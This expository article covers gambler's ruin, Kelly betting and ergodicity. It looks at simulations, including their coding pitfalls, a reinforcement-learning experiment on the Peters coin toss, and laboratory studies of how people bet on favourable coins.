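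In *Optimal Betting*, Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) derive fractional Kelly by subtracting a penalty for fluctuations from the growth rate. For an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, their penalty reduces the stake from 50% of wealth to about 20%. The growth rate falls from 0.13 to 0.08 a round, while the variance of logarithmic wealth per round falls from about 0.22 to 0.03. They also note that errors in estimating returns can lead investors to stake too much.

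### Fixed stakes and long odds

A Kelly player stakes less after every loss, but a gambler who stakes the same sum each time can be ruined by bad luck even when every bet is favourable. In *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, Whelan (2025) studies a gambler who stakes 1% of starting wealth on each bet and stops after tripling that wealth or going broke. Every bet has an edge, or expected profit, of 1% of the stake. Whelan varies the payoff and adjusts the chance of winning to keep the edge the same.

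| Profit from a win | Chance of winning a bet | Chance of ruin before tripling | Average final wealth | Chance of ruin with no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stake | 50.5% | 13% | 2.6 times the start | 13.5% |
| 2 stakes | 33.7% | 34% | 2.0 times the start | 37% |
| 20 stakes | 4.8% | 64% | 1.1 times the start | 91% |

The last column applies the equation behind Whelan's results to a gambler who never stops betting. At odds of 20 to 1, more than nine in ten such gamblers go broke, even though every bet is in their favour.

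Variance explains the difference. With a 1% edge, the gambler's expected profit takes 10,000 bets to reach 100 stakes, the size of the original fortune. The standard deviation of total profit over those bets is about 100 stakes when a win pays one stake, 142 when it pays two and 449 when it pays twenty. At even money, the gains from the edge build up before luck can do much harm. At 20 to 1, luck usually takes the gambler to zero or to the target long before the edge matters. Gamblers who go broke also miss later bets that would probably have made them money, so average final wealth falls too.

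Larger stakes have much the same effect as longer odds. Doubling the stake doubles the expected profit per bet but quadruples the variance. An even-money gambler who never stops has a 1.8% chance of ruin when staking 0.5% of starting wealth, 13.5% when staking 1%, and about 37% when staking 2%. Whelan found that stake size matters less when the odds are already long, because the variance is then high whatever the stake.

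The Kelly fraction accounts for both influences. For these bets it is the edge divided by the odds, which gives 1% at even money, 0.5% at 2 to 1 and 0.05% at 20 to 1. Whelan's gambler starts by betting the Kelly stake at even money, twice the Kelly stake at 2 to 1 and twenty times the Kelly stake at 20 to 1.

Variance helps a gambler when the edge is against them. With an edge of −1% and the same target, the chance of ruin falls from 98% at even money to 91% at 2 to 1 and 71% at 20 to 1. The house's advantage builds up over a long series of small, nearly even bets, but a few large wins can take the gambler to the target before that happens.

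### When the stake follows the last result

Online sports bettors stake more after winning and less after losing, according to a report by Xu and Harvey cited in *Survival Probability in Reactive Gambling* (Guha Roy, Peres and colleagues, 2025). The paper models an extreme form of this habit, in which the gambler first stakes one coin at even money, then doubles the target stake after every win and halves it after every loss. The actual stake never exceeds the money the gambler has. Each bet changes the gambler's wealth by the amount staked rather than by a fixed factor.

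Let x be the starting fortune in coins and p the chance of winning, strictly between 0 and 1. Guha Roy and colleagues prove that the gambler has some chance of never going broke if and only if x is above 2 and p is below 1/2. While p is below 1/2, winning more often steadily lowers the chance of survival, and in a fair or favourable game ruin is certain.

The two-coin figure is what an endless losing streak would cost, since the stakes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on add up to 2. At any later point, such a streak would cost twice the next stake. The gambler's spare money is what remains after setting that amount aside.

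Suppose the gambler has W coins and the next stake is B, so the spare money is W − 2B. After a loss, the gambler has W − B and the next stake is B/2, so the spare money is still W − 2B. After a win, the gambler has W + B but the next stake is 2B, so the spare money falls to W − 3B, a drop equal to the amount won.

| Toss | Fortune | Next stake | Spare money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 3 |
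| Loss | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Win | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Win | 5.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Win | 7.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 0 | none | none |

After the third win, the gambler has more money than ever but is certain to go bankrupt. The spare money is negative and can never recover, so a long enough losing streak will eventually take everything. Guha Roy and colleagues plot a sample game that starts with 4.5 coins. Bankruptcy becomes certain in round 8, when the gambler has 6.625 coins, and happens in round 15.

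If the coin is fair or favours the gambler, the stake keeps returning to one coin or more, and the gambler wins such stakes infinitely often, which takes more spare money than any starting fortune can supply. If losses are more common, the stake shrinks towards zero, and the total amount the gambler ever wins is finite. Survival then depends on whether that total stays below x − 2.

The calculation resembles the one for flat fees, where heads help because fees cost most after many halvings. For the reactive gambler, however, losses help, because wins cost most after the stake has doubled many times.

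Survivors in this game avoid ruin by losing so often that their stake shrinks to almost nothing and they practically stop betting. Their fortune settles at the remaining spare money, which is less than x − 2, so every survivor ends with a loss of more than two coins.

A gambler who starts with three coins has one coin to spare, so winning the first bet ruins them. When a gambler has one coin or less to spare, halving the spare money multiplies the chance of survival by exactly 1 − p, because the gambler must first lose once to restore the balance between spare money and stake. At p = 0.4, a gambler who starts with 2.5 coins is 60% as likely to survive as one who starts with three.

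### Choosing among bets to avoid ruin

A gambler who cannot change the stake may still be able to choose among bets. Computer scientists call this problem a solvency game. Each bet adds or removes a whole number of coins, with probabilities that do not depend on the gambler's wealth, and the only aim is to minimise the chance of ever going broke.

*On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (Guilmant, Luca and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bets. Bet A wins ten coins or loses one with equal chances, for an expected gain of 4.5 coins. Bet B wins one coin three times in four and otherwise loses one, for an expected gain of half a coin. A player with one coin left who chooses A has a one in two chance of immediate ruin, while one who always chooses B has a one in three chance of ever being ruined.

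A gambler who cares only about avoiding ruin should choose B at every level of wealth, even though A has nine times the expected gain. Each extra coin divides the chance of ruin by three for someone who always plays B, but only by about two for someone who always plays A. With ten coins, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 59,000 with B and 1 in 1,000 with A.

The best choice of bet can also depend on the exact number of coins a gambler has, even if the gambler is very rich. Suppose one bet wins a coin 80% of the time, loses one coin 10% of the time and loses two coins 10% of the time. A second bet wins a coin six times in seven and otherwise loses two. If a rich gambler always plays the same bet, each extra coin roughly halves the chance of ruin, whichever bet it is. The safest strategy is to play the second bet with an odd number of coins and the first with an even number, however large the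 fortune.

In 2012 Antonín Kučera conjectured that some optimal strategy always settles into a repeating pattern like this one as the fortune rises. Guilmant and colleagues proved the conjecture for games in which no bet can win more than one coin or lose more than two. They disproved it in general with a game in which losses can reach three coins and the only optimal strategy never settles into a repeating pattern.

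The complications matter only to a gambler who insists on the exact minimum. If at least one bet has a positive expected gain, a simpler plan can bring the gambler as close to the minimum as they like. They choose carefully while their fortune is small, and once it is above some level they always play that favourable bet.

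## Computer simulations: what they show and what they miss

A computer can simulate millions of coin tosses in seconds, which makes it easy to see how a favourable bet can lead to losses. Most published simulations use Peters and Gell-Mann's example, in which a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. Peters notes in *The infamous coin toss* that the game is now sometimes called "the Peters coin toss".

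Peters's coin is harsher than the fair double-or-halve coin. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical player's wealth falls by about 5% a round, so it shrinks towards zero even if money can be divided indefinitely.

The gap is already visible after ten flips. In *Feeling Lucky?*, Munro offers a game-show contestant with £100 ten flips of this coin, and shows an expected value of £163, a most likely outcome of £59 and a 62% probability of loss.

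Peters's page has two simulations. One keeps the game at ten rounds and lets the reader add players, which brings their average wealth closer to the line that rises 5% a round. The other follows a single player and lets the reader add rounds, which brings that player's growth rate closer to a loss of 5% a round.

### Ten thousand players with $100 each

In one published simulation, 10,000 players each started with $100 and bet everything on every toss of Peters's coin. The table compares the results with exact values from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of getting each possible number of heads.

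| Measure | Simulated | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Median after 100 rounds | $0.52 | $0.52 |
| Players who had lost money by round 100 | 86% | 86% |
| Players with more than $10,000 at round 100 | 171 | about 176 |
| Mean after 100 rounds | $16,697 | $13,150 |
| Mean after 1,000 rounds | $24 | about $1.5 × 10^23 |

The simulation gets the median and the shares of players right, but its mean depends mostly on one player. At round 100 the richest player had $117,183,281, which was 70% of all the wealth. Reaching that sum takes exactly 71 heads, and only about one in seven groups of 10,000 players includes anyone with at least that many. The other 9,999 players averaged about $4,980, which is closer to the mean that most groups of this size would have.

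By the method that gave 48 rounds for the double-or-halve bet, the average of 10,000 players follows the expected value of Peters's coin for about 97 rounds. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, give a simpler approximation for N players,

2 ln N / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the change in log wealth per round. For this coin σ² is 0.21, so the formula gives 88 rounds. After that, the largest fortune begins to dominate the average.

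The simulated average peaked around round 400 and then collapsed. By round 1,000, the richest player had about $242,000, or 98.5% of the remaining wealth. By round 2,000, the richest player had less than a millionth of a dollar. A group would need about 10^41 players for its average to follow the expected value for 1,000 rounds.

In a second run, 10,000 players each bet the Kelly fraction, which is 25% of wealth for this coin. Heads then adds 12.5% to a player's wealth and tails subtracts 10%. After 1,000 rounds, 95% of these players were ahead, and the median was almost $50,000. Luck still mattered a great deal, since the richest player held 36% of the group's wealth. Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds is about $25 million, so a typical Kelly player also falls far short of the mean.

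Players can also protect themselves by insuring one another. In an article on insurance, Peters simulated agents who repeatedly face a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. Five of them bought insurance from one another whenever a contract raised the buyer's typical growth rate, at a price that left the seller's growth rate unchanged. Another five judged contracts by expected wealth and never bought any. The insured group grew exponentially richer than the other group. As with pooling, this depends on the agents' losses not all coming at once.

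### A floor at one cent

None of the 10,000 players staking everything reached zero. Even 1,000 tails in a row would have left a player with about 10^−220 dollars, which a computer's ordinary number format can still represent. *Meetup Notes*, an account by members of a Seattle discussion group of checking Peters's claims, repeats that most players of this coin game "go bankrupt", but that is true only if money has a smallest unit.

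Simulation software often rules out bankruptcy. A classroom model from CSU Stanislaus multiplies each player's wealth by an adjustable "Up" or "Down" factor and sets no minimum wealth. Another mode draws the factor from a bell curve and raises any draw below 0.0001 to that value, so no single draw can wipe out a player. A third mode adds or subtracts a fixed sum and lets players who fall into debt keep betting.

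A simulation with a one-cent floor gives a very different result. After 1,000 rounds of Peters's coin, a player who started with $100 has about a 99.9% chance of having less than a cent. In a group of 10,000, about 13 players would have a cent or more, but only roughly four of them would never have fallen below a cent. Those four would be the only players left if the simulation removed everyone who fell below a cent. Rounding down to whole cents would eliminate even more players, because a player with one cent would still have one cent after heads and nothing after tails, and so could never recover.

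thiccy (2025), a co-founder of the trading firm Scimitar Capital, ran a similar simulation for the essay *The Jackpot Age*. It has 25,000 players who toss a coin 1,000 times, with heads doubling their wealth and tails taking 60% of it. The expected return is 20% a toss, but a typical player loses about 10.6%. Virtually all of the players ended with close to nothing, as the mathematics predicts. Breaking even takes 570 heads, and there is only about a one in eight chance that even one player in 25,000 has that many.

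The essay also attributes all of the expected value to the luckiest 0.0001% of outcomes, or one in a million, which greatly understates how rare the winners are. Most of the mean comes from players who toss around 833 heads, and the chance of doing so is less than 1 in 10^100. No simulation of this game that uses ordinary random tosses could include such a player.

### A whole-coin simulation to repeat

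The whole-coin game is a good test for a program because the exact share of ruined players is known at every round. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) recommends settling five things before writing any code: the aims, the way the program generates data, the quantities to estimate, the methods to compare and the measures of performance. A short plan covering these is enough for the double-or-halve bet.

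- Each of 10,000 players starts with 100 coins, tosses a separate fair coin and stakes everything, for up to 10,000 rounds.
- Heads doubles the player's coins. Tails halves them and rounds down.
- The first run has no fee. The second charges one coin after each toss, and a player who cannot pay it in full has zero.
- Players with zero stay at zero, and the program still counts them in every average.
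- At rounds 7, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the program records how many players are broke, the mean and median wealth of all players, and the richest player's share of the total. It also records the round in which each player goes broke.

The program can skip tosses for players who are already broke, which reduces the first run from 100 million tosses to about 11 million.

Morris and colleagues also advise starting with a small program with many checks, storing the state of the random number generator and publishing the code. The simulation here can be checked as early as round 7. A player can be broke by then only after seven straight tails, so about 78 of the 10,000 players should be broke, give or take 17.

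For later rounds, the standard error of a simulated share p with N players is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error of a simulated proportion is largest when the true proportion is 50%, and *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* suggests using that value to plan for the worst case. With 10,000 players, the largest possible standard error is half a percentage point. About 95% of correct programs should therefore give results within two standard errors of the true value, which is at most one percentage point.

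| Round | Exact share broke | Expected number broke | Range for 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.4% | 4,841 | 4,743 to 4,939 |
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 8,248 | 8,174 to 8,323 |
| 10,000 | 94.4% | 9,442 | 9,397 to 9,487 |

Halving the width of the ranges requires four times as many players. In the run with a fee, at least 55.1% of players should be broke by round 100 on average, so a count of fewer than 5,400 broke players would almost certainly mean a mistake in the code.

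### Errors that look like results

In a simulation, whether anyone is ever ruined can depend on how the code halves an odd number. Python's "//" operator rounds down, which gives the whole-coin game. The "/" operator keeps the fraction, so players never run out of coins. Python's "round" function sends an exact half to the nearest even number, so half a coin becomes zero but one and a half coins become two. Ruin is still certain, but a player with 100 coins needs eight straight tails to go broke instead of seven. JavaScript's "Math.round" turns half a coin into one coin, so nobody ever goes broke.

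A simulation can wrongly count some of its richest players as bankrupt when their fortunes grow too large for the program to store. A standard 64-bit whole number has room for 63 binary digits and a sign. A player who starts with 100 coins, a number seven binary digits long, has a 7 in 64 chance of outgrowing that limit before going broke. In many languages, doubling then drops the leading digit without warning, so a fortune of 2^62 coins becomes negative on the next head and zero on the one after. Python's built-in whole numbers have no such limit.

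The usual computer format for numbers with decimals can't store very small or very large values. Its smallest positive value is about 5 × 10^−324, and halving that gives zero. A 40% loss from that value rounds back up to it, so losses with Peters's coin never produce this false zero. Values above about 1.8 × 10^308 become "infinity", which remains infinity when halved. In a long enough simulation of the divisible double-or-halve bet, about half of the players would get stuck at zero and half at infinity, after 1.1 million rounds on average. Storing the logarithm of wealth instead avoids both problems.

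The average wealth of surviving players can rise even when the average over all players does not. Bilkent University's *Gambler's Ruin Model* follows 1,000 players who start with $100, and displays the mean wealth of the survivors beside the median wealth of all players. In a fair game the mean over all players stays near $100, so once half of them are bankrupt, the survivors have about $200 each on average. The gap between survivors and all players is much larger in the whole-coin double-or-halve bet. At round 100 the median survivor has between 4,096 and 6,400 coins, while the median over all players is four or six coins.

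Bilkent University's simulator runs for 400 rounds. If players of the double-or-halve bet started with a million coins, about 32% of them would be broke by then. The other 68% would also go broke eventually, but a simulation can only estimate the share ruined by its last round. Showing that all players eventually go broke requires a proof.

Simulating too few players mainly affects the estimate of the mean. Clark University asks students to simulate the double-or-halve coin and check whether their estimates settle as the number of trials grows. A later version of the exercise, Open Source Physics' *Multiplicative Process*, compares 4 rounds with 40. With 1,000 players, the average after 4 rounds is usually within 10% of the expected value, which is 2.44 times the start. After 40 rounds, the expected value is about 7,500 times the start. More than half of it comes from players with at least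 32 heads, but only about 9% of groups of 1,000 include such a player.

Simulating many groups shows how a typical group's average behaves. Peters and Klein simulated 10,000 groups of each size, starting with one member and doubling up to 1,024, and plotted the median group average. Their model's growth rates were close to those of Peters's coin. The typical group's average first rose with the expected value and later fell below its starting level. Each doubling of the group size delayed that fall by roughly the same amount of time.

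### When each descendant tosses its own coin

The mean describes a real population well if each member tosses its own independent coin. In an evolutionary variant of the 10,000-player simulation, the coin sets each individual's number of children instead of an amount of money. Heads gives 1.5 children and tails gives 0.6, then the parent dies and each child tosses its own coin. Fractions of a child are a simplification, but the results are similar when each individual has a random whole number of children with the same averages for heads and tails.

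The simulated population grew by about 5% a generation for 100 generations, matching the mean growth rate. With 10,000 individuals at the start, the expected final population is about 1.3 million. Chance should rarely move the result by more than 4%, because every generation adds more independent tosses.

A lineage of a million individuals gets a separate coin toss for each individual, while a player with a million dollars still gets only one. As with pooled wealth, the lineage's advantage disappears if one toss decides the outcome for everyone.

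### A learning program on Peters's coin

The simulated players so far have followed a fixed rule. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, instead let a program learn what share of its wealth to stake on each toss of Peters's coin. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts its behaviour to raise its expected total reward. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular learning algorithm, with its standard settings.

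The program trained on 100,000 games. In one version its reward was the money gained or lost in each round, and in the other it was the change in the logarithm of wealth. Baumann and colleagues then tested each version in 100 games of 1,000 rounds, starting with a wealth of 100.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
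| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first program was trained to maximise expected wealth, but it lost nearly everything in a typical game. Even its mean over the hundred test games was lower than the second program's, because those games did not include its rare large wins. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, well above that of the second program.

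A million games were probably still far too few to estimate expected wealth. A player who always staked 69% of their wealth would have the same median as the first program, but an expected wealth of about 4 × 10^16 after 1,000 rounds. The program may have varied its stake, but the comparison suggests that even a mean of 48,010 is a tiny fraction of its expected wealth. A perfect maximiser of expected wealth would stake everything and have a median of about 10^−21, so the program's imperfect learning made its typical losses smaller.

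The second program seems to have staked too little. Its mean and median both fit a constant stake of about 10%, whereas the Kelly fraction of 25% would have given a median of almost 50,000. Results varied between training runs, and some programs trained on the logarithm learned to stake nothing. Those programs still did far better than one that typically loses its money.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, return to this experiment and describe three ways to train a program that gains wealth on Peters's coin. One, for games whose rules the program does not know, estimates from past play how the size of wins and losses changes with current wealth, then rescales wealth so that the swings are about the same size at every level. When swings are proportional to wealth, as they are here, the right scale is the logarithm. Another estimates the typical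 growth rate from a moving window of recent results and makes that rate part of the program's goal.

The third method has the program face the same choice many times within each training game, so that gains and losses compound before it learns from them. Staking everything still gives the highest exact expected value, however many rounds are played. But according to Baumann and colleagues, very large gains become exceptionally rare as the games get longer, so the results the program learns from move closer to the most likely outcome. The shortage of rare winners that makes simulated averages too low therefore helps this method.

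Baumann and colleagues also give an example with an absorbing state. A delivery robot can take a direct route worth about 89 points a trip on average, with a 1% chance that someone destroys it, or a safe route worth 80. The direct route is better on average for a single trip, but a robot that always takes it can expect only 8,910 points before it is destroyed. The safe route passes that total on the 112th trip, so it has the higher expected value if the calculation covers enough trips. Considering more rounds does not change the choice with Peters's coin, because staking everything has the highest expected value however many rounds remain.

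## Experiments in which people bet on favourable coins

People who bet in experiments usually get a single game, whereas the learning program in the previous section practised on 100,000 games before its test. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Seventeen of them went bust.

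### Half an hour with a 60% coin

The instructions gave the chance of heads in bold type. On each flip, players could bet any part of their balance, from one cent up, on heads or tails at even money. At the end they received their balance, up to a maximum of $250. Players knew there was a maximum, but learned the figure only when they placed a bet that could take them to it. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms, and Haghani and Dewey had expected them to play well.

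This is Kelly's double-or-nothing bet with a 60% chance of winning, so the Kelly fraction is 20% of the balance, always on heads.

| Final balance | Share of players | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| $200 or more (counted as reaching the cap) | 21% | about $250 |
| $2 to $200 | 51% | $75 |
| Under $2 (counted as bust) | 28% | close to nothing |

The average payout was $91, and a third of the players finished with less than the $25 they had started with.

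Haghani and Dewey simulated players who always staked the same share of their balance on heads for 300 flips. With a stake of 10%, 15% or 20%, about 95% of players reached the cap, and the average payout was just under $240. With a stake of 5% or 40%, about 70% of players reached it. The 40% stake is twice the Kelly fraction, and its typical growth rate is about −0.2% a flip, which is close to zero, as in the fair double-or-halve bet. Many players who stake 40% still reach the cap because such large swings often multiply a balance by ten before wiping out most of it.

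The comparison is a little unfair to the real players because it assumes 300 flips in half an hour, or one every six seconds. The 61 players made only 7,253 bets in all, about 119 each, partly because some stopped early after going bust or reaching the cap. In 119 flips, a player who always bets 20% of their money reaches the cap roughly two times in three, and one who always bets 10% does so only about 40% of the time. Slow play could explain a good part of the gap between 21% and 95%, though it does not explain the busts.

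### Tails, doubling up and erratic stakes

A bet on tails loses 20% of the stake on average. Even so, 41 players (67%) bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Thirteen players chose tails in more than a quarter of their bets, and they were more likely to do so just after a run of heads. They may have thought tails was due. Disbelief in the stated odds seems a weaker explanation, since three quarters of those who answered a later question about it said they believed the coin was biased as described.

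The average stake was 15% of the balance, but individual players swung between stakes that were too small and too large. These swings slow growth even when the average stake seems sensible. Someone who alternates between staking nothing and staking 30% also averages 15%, but their balance typically grows by 0.7% a flip, compared with 1.9% for a player who stakes 15% every time.

Quite a few players thought they should raise their stakes after losses. Others made small bets of a constant size, apparently to avoid going bust. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and it did not obviously help two of them. One barely doubled the $25, and the other had only broken even after about 100 flips. Haghani and Dewey found no sign that players improved as the game went on.

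### What caused the busts

Eighteen players bet their entire balance on a single flip at some point. Such a bet had a 40% chance of losing everything if the player chose heads and a 60% chance if the player chose tails. If each of the 18 had done this once, on heads, about seven would have gone bust. In fact, 17 players went bust. Haghani and Dewey do not break these down by cause, so the other ten or so could have come from repeated all-in bets, all-in bets on tails, or much too large bets short of the full balance.

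Bad luck at a moderate stake can explain very few of the bankruptcies. A player who bets 20% of their money on heads every time has only about a 1% chance of holding less than $2 after 119 flips. Small fixed bets are also safe. A player who bets $1 each time has almost no chance of ever losing the whole $25, but with $5 bets the chance rises to 13%.

The one-cent minimum bet hardly matters. It stops a player who stakes 20% of the balance only when the balance falls to four cents or less. For a player who starts with $25, the chance of that is at most 1 in 625, by the limit on losses given earlier for Kelly players.

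The time limit cannot bankrupt anyone either, but it can make a low balance final. A player with just under $2 when the half hour ended counted as bust, but could have gone on betting. Getting back to $25 would typically have taken about 125 more flips at a 20% stake. The time limit mattered more to the half of the group who finished between the two extremes, since many of their balances were still rising.

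So the busts came almost entirely from the size of the stakes, including stakes on tails, where the right amount was zero.

### The best possible play

A constant stake is not quite the best plan when the game has a cap and a last round. Gwern Branwen's *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* gives the exact solution for 300 flips by working backwards from the end. With no flips left, a balance of w dollars is worth w. With b flips left, its value is

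V(w, b) = the largest value, over all stakes x, of 0.6 × V(w + x, b − 1) + 0.4 × V(w − x, b − 1),

where any balance above $250 counts as $250. The best plan pays $246.61 on average, compared with about $240 for Haghani and Dewey's constant stakes.

| Flips left | Best first stake from $25, in whole dollars | Average payout with best play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $25 | $43.20 |
| 4 | $10 | $45.40 |
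| 10 | $14 | $62.60 |
| 50 | $6 | $138.80 |
| 100 | $4 | $191.30 |
| 150 | $3 | $219.70 |

With three flips left, the best plan is to stake everything each time. Three wins turn $25 into $200, still below the cap, and a player who goes broke has few bets left to miss. With four flips left, a fourth doubling would bring the total to $400, with $150 wasted, so the best first stake drops to $10. With 100 or more flips left, the best first stake is below the Kelly rule's $5, because there is plenty of time to reach the cap and no reward for passing it.

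Without a cap, a player would maximise the average payout by staking everything on each of the 300 flips. The expected value would be about $14 trillion trillion, but the chance of finishing with any money would be about 3 in 10^67. The cap removes those enormous fortunes from the average, so the plan with the highest expected value also pays nearly every player well.

The real players averaged $91, which is 37% of the best possible average for 300 flips and 45% of the best possible average for 119 flips, about $204. Both benchmarks assume that the player knows the cap from the start, which Haghani and Dewey's players did not. Not knowing the exact bias would have hurt them much less than their actual errors did. In a variant where the player has to learn the bias from the flips, a good strategy earns only about $1 less on average than it would with a known bias, under one plausible set of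 starting beliefs.

### The same people with two kinds of bet

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people become more cautious when gains and losses multiply wealth instead of adding to it. They gave the same 18 people both kinds of bet on separate days. Haghani and Dewey's experiment could not test this because all its players faced the same game.

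Each day, a participant started with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and lay in a brain scanner, watching abstract images change the balance on a screen. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other day, each image multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from 0.447 to 2.239. Nobody told the participants about this difference. They had to learn what each image did by watching more than 300 of them.

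Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each a fair toss between a good image and a bad one. One of the multiplicative gambles paired the two most extreme factors, giving an expected return of 34% and a typical growth rate of zero, similar to the double-or-halve bet. The outcomes stayed hidden until the end of the day, when a computer picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their results to the participant's balance. Meder and colleagues paid out up to 2,000 kroner.

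They summarised each person's choices with a risk-aversion number, η. In their model, a small gain δx to someone with a balance of x is worth

δx × x^(−η).

At η = 0, a person values an extra krone equally whether rich or poor, and picks the gamble with the highest expected payout. At η = 1, they maximise the expected logarithm of their balance. Someone who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore have η = 0 when bets add and η = 1 when they multiply. Standard utility models, as Meder and colleagues applied them, predict the same η on both days.

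The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Every participant became more cautious when bets multiplied wealth, and the average increase was 1.001, with a 95% range of 0.83 to 1.17.

A simpler count of the choices supports the theory less clearly. Only 25 of the 312 choices each day distinguished maximising expected money from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. On the multiplicative day, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time, as the growth theory predicts. On the additive day they should mostly have taken the other option, but they split almost evenly. The choices therefore give direct evidence that people move towards maximising typical growth when bets multiply wealth, but the evidence that they maximise expected money when bets add or subtract fixed amounts depends much more on the fitted model.

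Participants whose η was closer to the predicted value also made choices with faster long-run growth. This is almost true by definition of the predicted value, so it adds little support for the theory.

### Later experiments

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, tested more people with fewer choices. Each of the 81 respondents chose one bet from each of 80 pairs, half additive and half multiplicative, with the amounts or factors shown on the screen. Except in a few easy check questions, the two bets in a pair had the same expected value but different risk. The safer bet had the higher typical growth rate only in the multiplicative pairs. Some respondents saw a running clock, which was meant to make them choose by intuition.

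The clock made no difference to additive choices. In the multiplicative pairs, respondents with a clock chose the safer bet more often than those without one, a gap that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues concluded that people intuitively favour typical growth. But they compared people with and without a clock in each setting, and did not measure whether the same person became more cautious when bets multiplied. Another problem is that the payment scheme rewarded taking risks, because only the six respondents with the most capital at the end won cash.

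Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication, reported in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They registered their design and analysis in advance. They excluded ten people, mostly for failing to learn the images, and tested 58 others. Participants made 160 choices in each setting. This time they could see their balance, every choice changed it immediately, and their payout was proportional to the final balance. The payout averaged 500 kroner and could reach 5,000.

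| | People | η when bets add | η when bets multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for fastest growth | | 0 | 1 |
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

All 58 participants had a higher η in the multiplicative setting, but this is slightly less striking than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. The group's η for multiplicative bets is also fairly uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.66 to 1.46. People who were more cautious than others in one setting also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

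Overlapping teams in Copenhagen produced both the original result and the replication, and Ole Peters, who developed the growth theory, co-wrote the replication. The advance registration makes selective analysis less likely, but a test by an unconnected laboratory would still be useful. Meder and colleagues had said the effect should be replicated at several centres before anyone treated it as general.

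### Objections and replies

During training in the first experiment, Meder and colleagues showed participants only sequences in which the balance stayed between zero and 5,000 kroner. In a blog post, Collins simulated sequences without these limits and found that 90% of the additive ones fell below zero, while 92% of the multiplicative ones rose above 5,000. Participants never saw the worst additive runs or the best multiplicative ones, which could have made multiplication look more dangerous. Meder and colleagues replied that the limits had made the two days more alike and did not affect the gambles people later chose between. Skjold and colleagues removed the limits from the training and found the same shift, so the limits probably did not cause it.

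Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), commenting on an early version of the work in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, objected that participants never received the result of any single gamble, only a final sum from the ten paid rounds. Utility theory should therefore apply to the possible final sums, but Meder and colleagues had applied it to each choice as if it were the only one. No participant could have worked out the probabilities of those sums. People tend to avoid gambles with unknown or complicated odds, and compounding is harder to judge than addition, so that difficulty alone could make them more cautious when bets multiply.

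The second experiment partly addresses this, because participants saw every result, learned the images about equally well in both settings, and shifted by a similar amount in the first and second halves of the session. Still, a balance 100 rounds ahead is harder to predict when it compounds, even if participants can see their current balance.

Doctor and colleagues also noted that people may not treat a 50% chance as exactly 50%. Meder and colleagues left this possibility out of their version of prospect theory, the leading psychological model of risky choice. Because the odds were even in both settings, the omission seems more likely to distort both estimates than to create the gap between them.

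Ordinary utility theory can also explain some of the shift without any change in a person's attitude to risk, an argument Collins attributes to Adam Goldstein. Someone who has $190 and always maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth should refuse a single toss of a fair coin that wins $50 or loses $40, since the bet only becomes attractive at wealth above $200. If they can make the bet twice, they will take the second bet after winning the first, when they have $240, but can stop at $150 if they lose. This makes taking the first bet very slightly better than refusing it, so the person looks less cautious although their utility function is the same. When bets instead multiply wealth, a person with this utility function makes the same choice however many rounds remain.

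Collins doubted that this explained the first experiment, because participants could not see whether they had won and so could not adjust. In the second experiment they could, so showing the balance removed one objection but strengthened this one. Skjold and colleagues compared their theory only with a version of expected utility in which people consider one choice at a time. The effect is tiny in the two-bet example, and nobody has shown that it could shift η by a whole unit. A test against a forward-looking version of utility theory would show how much it contributes.

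Researchers still disagree about what the experiments prove. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) argued that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. Peters and ten co-authors replied that the laboratory results came from cases where the growth theory and expected utility predict different choices. Ford and Kay responded that their criticism was still unanswered.

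Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only how people choose their stakes. With three flips left in Haghani and Dewey's game, a player who wants the highest average payout should stake everything, while one who wants the highest typical growth should stake 20% of their money. The experiment can't show which aim is rational, but it can reveal choices that serve neither, such as betting on tails.

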